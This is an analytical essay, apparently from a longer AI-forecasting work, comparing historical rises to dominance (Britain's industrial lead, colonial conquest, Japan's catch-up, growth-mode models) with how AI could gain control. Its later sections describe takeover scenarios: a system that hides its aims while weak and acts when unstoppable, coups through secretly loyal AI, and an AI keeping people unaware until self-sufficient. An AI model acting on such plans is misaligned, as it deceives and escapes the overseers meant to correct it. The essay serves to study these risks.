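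Between 1820 and 1870, Britain's growth advantage over the rest of the world averaged 1.1 percent a year. A constant advantage of that size would give a rise time of about 250 years, but Britain's lasted less than a century before others caught up. The shares for 1820 are rough. Bolt and van Zanden grade the evidence for most regions in that year as low quality because it rests on proxies rather than production records.

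Britain's growth was slow by modern standards. Broadberry estimates in *British Economic Growth and Development* that output per person grew 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870. He thinks Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy rarely shrank. The world economy began to accelerate only after 1820, according to GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024).

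### When Europe overtook China

Historians call Europe's economic lead over Asia the Great Divergence, after Kenneth Pomeranz's book *The Great Divergence* (2000). Pomeranz compared the richest parts of each continent, such as England and the Yangtze delta, and argued that they had similar living standards until the late eighteenth century. He thought Britain then overcame a shortage of land and fuel by using its coal and produce from the Americas. If he is right, Europe's lead was only a few decades old when Britain attacked China.

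Broadberry, Guan and Li, in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, date Europe's lead earlier. They estimated Chinese output per person from 980 to 1850 and compared it with similar estimates for Europe. Batson (2017), in *The divergence over the Great Divergence is narrowing*, quotes them as finding that China was richer than Britain around 1090, but that Britain had caught up by 1400. Italy was ahead of China by 1300, though the richest parts of China may still have matched the richest parts of Europe then. By 1750, the gap was so large that even the richest parts of China were behind.

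Tax records give a rough check on how rich the Yangtze delta was. In 1753 it paid about 45 percent more land tax per person than China as a whole. If incomes there were higher by the same proportion, older estimates imply they were about 60 percent of British incomes. Taxes may not have tracked incomes this closely, but the delta would have had to be far richer than this estimate for Pomeranz's date to be right.

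China's decline accounts for much of the gap. Bolt and van Zanden report that two independent teams found that Chinese output per person fell by about a third during the eighteenth century. Total output didn't fall in the same way because the population grew quickly. In the published version of their article, Broadberry and colleagues conclude that the divergence began earlier than Pomeranz and like-minded historians had said, but later than older Eurocentric writers had believed.

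### From economic lead to conquest

The First Opium War began after Chinese officials destroyed opium that British merchants were selling illegally in Canton. Britain sent a fleet in 1840, and the fleet's most effective new weapon was the steamship. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer, could enter rivers too shallow for large warships and tow sailing ships against the wind and current. In 1842 the fleet went up the Yangtze and captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal carried grain north to Beijing. China made peace within weeks. It gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid an indemnity.

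Twenty years earlier, China's economy had been nearly six times the size of Britain's. Britain won because it could concentrate modern ships and guns on a few vital points, while much of China's output went to feeding several hundred million people. Britain gained ports and trading rights but did not gain control of China.

The historian Daniel Headrick wrote in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800, 67 percent in 1878 and 84 percent in 1914. The economist Harry Magdoff gave almost identical figures and explained that they include Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States. He added that Europeans already claimed about 55 percent in 1800 but did not effectively control much of it. So part of the later increase came from occupying land that Europeans already claimed.

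European control spread fastest in Africa, from about 10 percent of the continent in 1870 to about 90 percent in 1914, by commonly quoted estimates. Headrick argued that new technology had made conquest cheap. Quinine protected soldiers from malaria, steamboats carried them inland, and quick-firing guns let small forces defeat large armies. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed about 10,000 men and lost 48. Ethiopia stayed independent partly because it had bought modern rifles and artillery and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

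Military dominance therefore came long after the economic lead. If north-western Europe was ahead of China by about 1700, some 140 years passed before Britain could impose terms on China, and nearly two centuries before Europeans partitioned Africa. Measured from around 1760, when the first industrial economy emerged, the delays were about 80 and 120 years. Europeans had to develop steamships and better guns, and find a way to survive malaria, before they could turn higher incomes into military dominance.

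### How Japan caught up

Japan saw what had happened to China and began to copy Western industry and weapons after a change of government in 1868. It hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and bought warships from British yards. It defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

Japan's incomes took much longer to catch up with Britain's. In Bolt and van Zanden's data, Japanese output per person was 27 percent of Britain's in 1870 and only 30 percent in 1910. It reached 45 percent in 1940, fell to 28 percent by 1950 after defeat in the Second World War, and then rose to 90 percent by 1970. Between 1950 and 1970, Japan's output per person grew by more than 8 percent a year, partly because the country could adopt techniques that others had already developed. Japan had overtaken Britain by 1980.

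Japan needed less than 40 years to defeat a European great power but more than a century to match British incomes. A country that is behind can first copy the techniques most useful in war.

Britain tried to prevent other countries from copying its technology. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until the 1820s and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but these measures failed. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run spinning machines in an English mill, left for the United States in 1789 and built similar ones from memory. American output per person reached the British level around 1880 according to the corrected Maddison data, while Broadberry dates the American lead to the beginning of the twentieth century.

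### Hanson's growth modes

The Industrial Revolution may be one of a series of jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled world output over the past two million years and found that three "modes" of exponential growth fitted the data well.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Became the larger part of the economy |
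|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

Hanson combined an old mode of size x with a new one of size y as

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When a is 1, the two modes add up. When a is large, the economy switches almost at once to whichever mode is larger. When a is close to 0, the modes strengthen each other and the change is gradual. Hanson estimated that a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which also made farming more productive.

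The formula also shows how long each transition took. The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the rates of the two modes, g for the old and h for the new. The weight on the new mode follows a logistic curve with slope a(h − g), so it goes from 20 to 80 percent in

2.77/[a(h − g)] years.

By this measure, Hanson's numbers give a transition of about 1,500 years for farming and about 270 years for industry, from 1885 to 2155. The industrial transition is shorter in years but much longer relative to the doubling time of its growth mode, which is why he calls it smoother.

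Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next jump were of similar size, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Suppose such growth began in a country with 1 percent of world output while the rest of the world hardly grew. At two weeks per doubling, its share of world output would reach 20 percent in about nine weeks and 80 percent about eight weeks later. Hanson's most plausible dates for the next transition range from 2067 to 2120, depending on which earlier mode he used for comparison. In an abstract of a later version, he says more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days within the next century.

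These forecasts extrapolate from two transitions in output, plus an earlier transition from the growth of animal brains. A simpler model that only adds the modes together needs four modes and gives possible doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. The preferred model has also overestimated growth so far. It implies that world output would grow by about 5.5 percent a year around 2020, but actual growth in the 2010s was about 3 percent.

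A new mode might be visible before it dominates, since it would start as a small sector that grows much faster than everything around it. Hanson gives science as an example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

### Garfinkel's doubts about the data

Other researchers see a continuous acceleration instead of separate jumps. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer proposed that growth speeds up in proportion to the size of the world economy, because more people have more ideas. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found very little evidence that this happened before the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Using Kremer's figures up to 1700, Garfinkel could not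 rule out a constant growth rate.

The same problem affects Hanson's model. His output series is mostly derived from population estimates, and his doubling time for the hunting era depends heavily on two guesses about the size of the human population hundreds of thousands of years ago. Garfinkel considers three exponential growth modes the neatest alternative to Kremer's model, but he thinks it more likely that preindustrial growth was irregular and stayed below some rough limit.

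Paul Christiano accepted much of this criticism but not the conclusion. He agreed that an error of 50 percent in the population for AD 1 could change the apparent pattern of growth, and that real errors might be larger. But he argued that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and that a single continuous process explains this with fewer assumptions than several separate jumps. Garfinkel replied that the centuries around the Industrial Revolution could be one long transition.

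The researcher David Roodman, in a reply to Garfinkel, pointed out that growth needn't be proportional to size to keep accelerating. He writes the growth rate as

g = sYᴮ,

where Y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. Kremer's hypothesis sets B at 1, but any value above 0 leads to infinite output in a finite time if nothing intervenes. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 for the past 12,000 years. He also conceded that output in 1820 was higher than his model expected from earlier data, so the acceleration may have come in bursts.

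Whether growth accelerates continuously or in jumps may matter little for forecasting world output, but it matters more for the balance of power. If growth depends on an economy's size, the largest economy should pull ahead, whereas a jump to a new mode of growth favours the country that adopts that mode first. The second account better fits the case of Britain, which had about 3 percent of world output in 1700 and overtook much larger rivals in military power.

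### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers what would happen if growth did depend on the size of each country's economy. He expects it to once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do both mental work and, through robots, physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. Countries can't add workers that easily today. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

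His simplest model sets each country's growth rate at kY, so that

dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01. The leader grows by 2 percent a year and the other by 1 percent. After 40 years their outputs are

2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 and 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67.

| Year | Leader's output | Other's output | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share |
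|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2% | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 10% | 86% |
| 48 | 50 | 1.92 | 50% | 96% |

Nearly all of the leader's gain comes at the end. Its output would become infinite in year 50, so some physical limit must stop it earlier. The smaller country follows the same path 50 years behind and would eventually reach the same limit, so Davidson thinks even an enormous lead could be temporary, unless the leader used it to seize resources that nobody yet owns. The largest of these resources are in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

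This result requires growth to speed up as an economy gets larger. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls this a "knife-edge" condition. If AI replaces workers, output depends only on capital K (machines and AI systems) and is proportional to K^α, so the growth rate of capital is proportional to K^(α−1). If α is above 1, growth accelerates and the leader pulls away, but if α is even slightly below 1, growth slows as the economy expands and the smaller country can catch up. Nobody has measured α for an economy run by AI, and past growth provides little evidence about it. China had a third of world output in 1820, and its share nearly halved in the next 50 years.

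### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson first considers trade. If countries trade freely, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc rather than the size of each member. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it cut itself off, the other 75 percent could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

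Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level through its lead in AI. He says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. But this matches Maddison's older estimates only if we count from 1500. From 1700 to 1870, Britain's share roughly tripled. Applying that smaller increase in the same way, to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, would put the United States at just over 50 percent, barely enough for the argument. Davidson adds that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

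No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, which an isolated United States would have to reinvent. Davidson isn't convinced that this dependence would stop a leader from outgrowing the rest of the world. He supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If all countries lost equally, the leader would keep its share of world output, and it would recover quickly if output then doubled every year. The leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms. Still, a leader that depended more than others on foreign parts would lose more, and its share might fall below half of world output just when it needed a majority.

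### Copying the leader

For Davidson, the hardest objection to answer is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's techniques to its rivals. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can buy, steal or copy it. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computation, made similar systems easier to build.

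Ordinary business would spread the technology further. AI could supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI services to, say, German manufacturers, and the resulting robots could build more robots in Germany. But location doesn't determine who benefits. Europeans built railways and mines in their colonies and kept control of many of them for decades. Davidson leaves open whether American companies would own much of the new industry abroad.

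A LessWrong commenter on Forethought's essay argued that techniques would spread between countries too slowly to matter, because leaks and spying happen at human speed. If a country made progress a hundred times as fast as normal, its techniques wouldn't spread a hundred times as fast. If rivals are always five years behind, the leader's output is 16 percent larger than theirs when growth is 3 percent a year, but 32 times as large when output doubles every year.

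This assumes that the delay stays the same. Rivals with capable AI systems could use them to analyse stolen designs and products, which might shorten the delay. If it fell to six months, the leader would be only about 40 percent ahead at the same growth rate. The size of the lead depends on how many times output doubles during the copying delay, and we can't work that out from historical delays measured in years.

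### The fear of setting a precedent

Davidson's last objection is that people might refuse to join a winning bloc if they foresaw that some of its members could later outgrow the rest. For example, if 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 could join together and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25.

He doubts that the fear would stop a country, because its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away. A shared ideology might hold an alliance together, or the members might use AI to make binding promises. Some groups might accept the danger anyway, since groups stage coups despite the risk of being overthrown in turn.

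### The effort needed to stay ahead

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad, keep out spies and hackers, and prevent rivals from taking apart its chips and robots. These measures would make the country poorer in the short run. Many Americans would also object to excluding other democracies from trade.

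He thinks a government might do it anyway in two situations. A small group that had seized power could use obedient AI systems to run the state and forbid such sales. More probably, the United States and its allies could extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could head a similar bloc if it gained the lead in AI.

A single company could coordinate itself more easily but would start with far less capital. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI acquires machinery worth 1 trillion dollars, compared with about 400 trillion in the rest of the world. If that machinery could copy itself every month, it would be worth 512 trillion dollars after nine months. He thinks growth that fast is possible but unlikely soon after AGI. The government would also have strong reasons to intervene, because that much industry could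 produce weapons.

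## How far these speeds carry over to an artificial agent

Every rise described so far had limits on its speed. A virus variant could spread only as fast as one infection led to the next, early farmers had to walk, and an Inca emperor had to feed his army and find governors he could trust. Some of these limits would slow an AI system just as much, and others would hardly affect it.

### What set the pace

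| Precedent | What set the pace | Would it limit an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Virus variants | About five days from one infection to the next | Hardly, since software copies itself in minutes if there are computers to run it |
| Early farmers | Large families, short moves, a generation between moves | No |
| Animal groups in the fossil record | Evolution of new forms, the wait for an incumbent to disappear | Mostly not, since developers can redesign a model within months |
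| Early humans | Slow accumulation of knowledge, errors in copying it | Partly, since new knowledge still takes experiments |
| Empires | Marching, supplies, slow messages, disloyal governors | Partly, since messages are instant but armies and police are not |
| Small expeditions | Finding allies and reaching the ruler before defenders adapted | Yes, while people hold the weapons and the offices |
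| Industrial economies | Building machines, training workers | Yes for machines, no for workers |

For an artificial agent, the biological limits mostly disappear but the physical and political ones remain, so we can't convert historical speeds to AI speeds by multiplying them all by one number. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which people spend 90 thinking and designing and 10 waiting for deliveries, for permits and for concrete to set. An AI system that thinks 100 times as fast would need 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 weeks, which is only about nine times as fast, and even faster thinking couldn't bring the total below 10 weeks.

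### Counting in generations or doublings

One proposal is to measure time in generations instead of years. The extinction of the moa took several thousand times as long as the rise of Delta in Britain, but each took between three and seven generations. Doublings of the ratio between newcomer and incumbent could also serve as the unit, since a rise time is always four of them.

An AI system has no single generation time, so it doesn't follow that it would also need only a few generations. The table shows how long seven "generations" would last for five different generation lengths. The nine months is a measurement, the four years is the length of an American presidential term, and the rest are round figures for illustration.

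| If one generation is | Its length | Seven generations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a finished model | 10 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Developing the next leading model | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| A doubling of new AI computing capacity | 9 months | 5 years |
| Building a chip plant | 3 years | 21 years |
| Changing a government by election | 4 years | 28 years |

The choice of clock alone changes the result more than 200,000-fold, so the conversion is useful only once we know which step delays the others.

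Copying will rarely be that step. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI can achieve in minutes the population growth that takes humans hundreds of years. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. But those copies ran on existing computers, and further growth needs more computers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months. If the number of copies grew at that rate, it would reach 2 billion after about 13 doublings, or ten years. Copies would then make up a fifth of the combined population of copies and people.

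More efficient software would shorten this wait, and larger models would lengthen it. Yudkowsky and Soares also put little weight on such head counts, because they doubt that one copy will ever be much like one person. Still, the calculation shows that an agent that can copy itself in minutes may have to wait years for the hardware to run its copies.

Another way to convert these speeds is to accelerate history as a whole. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, cites Christiano's description of a slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution made 10 to 100 times faster. Britain's growth advantage in the nineteenth century corresponded to a rise time of about 250 years, which would shrink to between 2.5 and 25 years. The 80 years between the first industrial economy and the First Opium War would become ten months to eight years. This conversion works only if shipyards, armies and parliaments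 speed up along with research.

Researchers have begun to estimate how much the slow steps matter. *Plan A*, an agenda for further work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, estimates that cutting the computing power available for AI research to a tenth would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The estimate implies that the speed of progress is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.78, since 10^0.78 is about 6. The 80 percent range for the slowdown is 3.5 to 8, which corresponds to exponents from 0.54 to 0.9. The agenda also lists the doubling time of robots among the questions that still need a proper model.

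### An AI-run economy that doubles every year

Suppose AI systems run an economy of their own, with factories, power stations and robots, which doubles every year. The rest of the world economy doubles every 20 years, or grows about 3.5 percent a year. A doubling time of d years means a growth rate of ln(2)/d, so the AI economy's growth advantage is

s = 0.693/1 − 0.693/20 ≈ 0.66 per year,

and its rise time is

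T = 2.77/0.66 ≈ 4.2 years.

If the agent starts at 0.1 percent of world output, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's must grow about 250-fold before its share reaches 20 percent. That takes ln(250)/0.66 ≈ 8.4 years, twice as long as the rise that follows. Its share would be 1.4 percent after four years, 16 percent after eight and 73 percent after twelve.

The premise is easy to dispute. *Plan A* predicts that AI will make economic growth explosive, but it reports that mainstream economists expect world growth to stay near 3 percent a year. Neither side has observed an economy that runs without human workers.

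Even if the AI economy doubles every year at first, these estimates assume that several things stay the same. If the rest of the world adopts enough of the new technology to double every two years, the rise time grows to 8 years and the climb to 20 percent takes 16. If the rest of the world catches up completely after five years, the AI economy stays below 3 percent for good. A shortage of chips or electricity would have much the same effect as a smaller s. Machinery that copied itself every month, as in Davidson's example of a company, would shorten the rise time to about four months and the climb to 20 percent to about eight months.

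The formula also leaves out force. A government that felt threatened could seize the factories in year four, when they produce 1.4 percent of world output, if the factories are on its territory and its army still obeys it. An "AI-run economy" is a sector, which thousands of firms with human shareholders might own. In that case, no single agent would become dominant when the sector passed 50 percent of world output.

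### What would make an AI system faster

The ability to copy finished minds has no close parallel among earlier agents. Training a person takes about two decades and starts over with every child, whereas a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its computers can support. *Takeoff* describes a hardware overhang, in which the computers to run many powerful systems exist before the software does. Once someone wrote the software, a large population could appear almost immediately. Mammals after the asteroid similarly had a continent to fill, but they also had to evolve larger bodies and wait for the forests to return. In 2026 other models already occupy most AI chips, so a newcomer would have to outbid them, replace them or break in.

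AI systems also inherit knowledge more completely than people do. A copy has everything the original learned in training, so it avoids the copying errors that may have led Tasmanians to lose some of their skills. The dispute over human evolution is partly about whether the human writings that models learn from also contain a further sudden leap in power.

The third advantage, coordination, is more speculative. Disloyal governors limited the size of early empires. If a thousand copies of one system had the same aims, they could act as governors who never rebelled, and that limit would no longer apply. But copies of the same system now work for different customers with opposed interests, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that today's fleets do not all work in harmony. Similarity is also a weakness, because a defender who found a way to stop one copy might be able to stop them all. *Takeoff*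 compares a world of near-identical AI systems to a crop monoculture, in which one flaw can affect every plant.

### What would hold it back

An AI system depends on its human rivals more than any earlier conqueror depended on theirs. People make its chips, run its power stations and replace its broken parts. The Mongols could destroy a city and ride on, but an AI system that disabled the electricity industry would lose its own power supply.

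Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could rely on human infrastructure until it could do without people. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. They point out that humans built a technological civilisation from nothing, and that a superintelligence would start with that civilisation's machines. The comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence could become self-sufficient, but not that it could do so quickly, because humans took about 300,000 years. How long it would need depends on the doubling times of robots and factories, which nobody has modelled well. Until it was self-sufficient, it would have to keep people cooperative, or at least unaware.

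The incumbents also have warning. Governments and AI companies have read about AI takeovers for years, and outside evaluators now inspect the leading companies' systems. Atahualpa, by contrast, had never heard of Cortés, and biologists on Guam took decades to identify snakes as the cause of the island's bird losses. But warning only helps if the incumbents act on it, and Tlaxcala's leaders judged the Spaniards worth having as allies even after fighting them.

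Finally, the ease of copying also helps the rivals close behind the leader. A country that wanted Britain's cotton mills had to lure away a mechanic like Samuel Slater and then build the machines, whereas a thief who takes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say China could probably soon steal the recipe for training a leading system, and perhaps the weights as well.

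Several evenly matched AI systems might keep each other from taking over without keeping people in charge. Spain's rivalry with Portugal, for example, did little to protect the Incas from conquest.

### Three accounts of how AI could gain control

In the best-known account, one leading system seizes power. In the version Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*, the system improves itself until it is far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It behaves well while it is weak, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar. They argue that soon after AI systems are smart enough to take over with a million copies, a million copies will be running.

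The small expeditions are the nearest precedent. An AI system that controlled an army's communications might give orders through an existing hierarchy, as Pizarro did. At his pace, the first decisive success would take months and secure control would take years. An AI system might be faster, because it would have no ocean to cross and could attempt many things at once. But Cortés took Tenochtitlan with about a hundred local warriors for every Spaniard, and those warriors had their own reasons to fight. A system with no body would also need human helpers, or large numbers of machines. Kokotajlo's cases suggest that an outsider can find such helpers when its opponents are divided.

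Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry more about people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that AI could help a very small group, such as a head of state or the leaders of an AI company, seize a country. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do the same work could be loyal to one person, either openly or because someone secretly built in that loyalty during development. A few people might also have sole access to the systems that are best at planning and cyberattack.

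The precedent here is a change of regime, in which a new ruler takes over a working state. Taagepera's method leaves these changes out. Alexander gained most of the Persian empire in about a decade, and modern coups often succeed or fail within days. The conspirators inherit tax offices, courts and a chain of command, and need not build an economy or manufacture robots, so the slowest processes in the earlier table hardly apply to them. But they gain only one country, and to dominate the world they would still have to conquer or outgrow the others. Davidson's growth argument suggests that this would take a deliberate effort to keep their technology from spreading.

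Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a third route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which nobody seizes power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, since a firm that refuses to automate loses business to firms that automate. Losing influence over one institution also makes it harder for people to keep influence over the others. For example, a state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to respond to angry voters.

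This resembles replacement by faster growth, perhaps most closely the history of bryozoans, in which the older group lost share without shrinking. People could likewise grow richer in absolute terms while their share declined. Livestock are a less comfortable comparison, since they are numerous but humans decide how many there will be.

*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) summarises a milder version considered by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg. They ask whether humans and AI could merge into a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes once did to form the complex cell. People would supply energy and reproduction, and AI would handle information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. They note that many such transitions produced stable forms of life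 despite a loss of autonomy, though this may not reassure people who expect to lose theirs.

The gradual route is the slowest of the three, since firms and voters have to accept each step. But it may become irreversible early, without any event to mark the change. The routes can also combine. A government that has handed most of its administration to AI systems would be easier for a conspirator, or one of the systems, to capture.

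### The pace of AI research in late 2026

The most detailed evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Lorica (2026) summarises the study in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, a leading AI company. It examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

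The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling overall progress would require a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If software accounted for half of earlier progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Improving software requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, software progress is proportional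 to the square root of labour, so a threefold gain takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic employees' informal estimates average about twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this is due to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more computers for experiments as well. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to

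(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If both doubled, progress would double, and computing power would account for 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. After adjusting for this, he estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings strongly support the view that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately support the view that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He reasons that extra labour alone had roughly doubled progress, so a shortage of computing power can't be a strict limit yet, though it could become one later. The case for continued acceleration is weaker if Tadepalli is right that computing power for research grew as well. Davidson still expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster without any runaway effect.

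Lifland and colleagues drew the boldest conclusion. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, an acceleration as large as the one they now infer had a less than 4 percent chance under their most aggressive model. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Such large swings within a year, driven mostly by one study of one company, are a reason to treat any particular date with caution, though they give little reason to expect slow progress, since the latest surprise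 was that progress was faster than expected.

### How far ahead the leader is

Fast progress doesn't by itself give anyone a large lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the research group Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first on a different index, with GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. The ranking also varies by subject, with OpenAI's model ahead in robotics and scientific research tasks and Anthropic's ahead in physics reasoning and factual knowledge.

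These comparisons cover only public models, and a company may be further ahead with unreleased ones. A lead could also grow quickly if just one company accelerated. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a rival and then progresses twice as fast. After a year it is 15 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. If both companies double their pace instead, the gap in ability stays the same, but the leader's head start shrinks to six weeks.

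Countries are less evenly matched than companies. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. But AI capabilities can spread without the chips. In a controlled test, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

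### From capability to control

Britain's military power lagged its economic lead by decades, and an AI's control could likewise lag behind its capability. Almost all the current evidence on AI is about capability, mostly on tasks with clear answers.

Current models already show a gap between measured capability and practical effect. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

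To measure control, we would have to track how much money AI systems can spend without approval, which power grids and weapons they operate, and whether anyone could still switch them off without unacceptable losses. These measures could change at a very different speed from test scores. An AI system could become better than any general at planning a war while every army still took orders from people. A company or ministry can also hand real authority to a mediocre system in an afternoon. The delay between capability and control might be short in the first two accounts of takeover, because both rely on capturing existing institutions. It would be longer for an AI system that had to build its own factories first.

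### Reasoning from a handful of precedents

These precedents provide few independent cases for forecasting AI. There are thousands of empires and virus lineages, but they represent only a few kinds of rise to dominance. The cases are also connected. Pizarro learned from Cortés, and the spread of humans, the growth of empires and the Industrial Revolution all happened within one species.

We could learn little from seven cases even if they were independent. Suppose seven unrelated newcomers had become dominant and none had done so in less than a week. If a fraction f of all such rises were that fast, the chance of seeing none in seven would be (1 − f)⁷. This chance falls below 5 percent only when f exceeds about 35 percent, so we could not rule out that a third of rises take less than a week.

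People also chose these cases because the newcomer won. The rise times of Alpha and Delta, for example, don't show how often a newcomer wins, and they probably overstate the usual speed. By Haldane's rule, a mutant with a 10 percent advantage is about twice as likely to survive its first generations as one with a 5 percent advantage, and it then takes over about twice as fast. The winners therefore include more than their share of fast risers. The fossil record has the opposite bias, because it can't show rises that took only centuries. We can't calculate how far the two biases cancel.

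A larger difficulty is that the incumbents in these cases did not build the newcomers. AI developers can, at least for now, inspect an agent's internal workings, copy it for testing and decide how many more to run, none of which the Aztecs could do with the Spanish. Developers can also control how fast AI advances, as *Plan A* assumes when it estimates how much a cut in computing power would slow progress. But they also fund the newcomer's growth, teach it what they know and connect it to their own infrastructure, whereas the Aztecs gave Cortés no such help before he landed.

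The closest human parallel may be the Mamluks of Egypt. In the 1240s the sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought many enslaved boys and young men from the steppe and had them trained as an elite guard loyal only to him. A few months after he died in 1249, the guard killed his son and took over the state. The Mamluks already had human ambitions when he bought them, whereas an AI system's aims come largely from its training, which could make it either more loyal than they were or much harder to understand.
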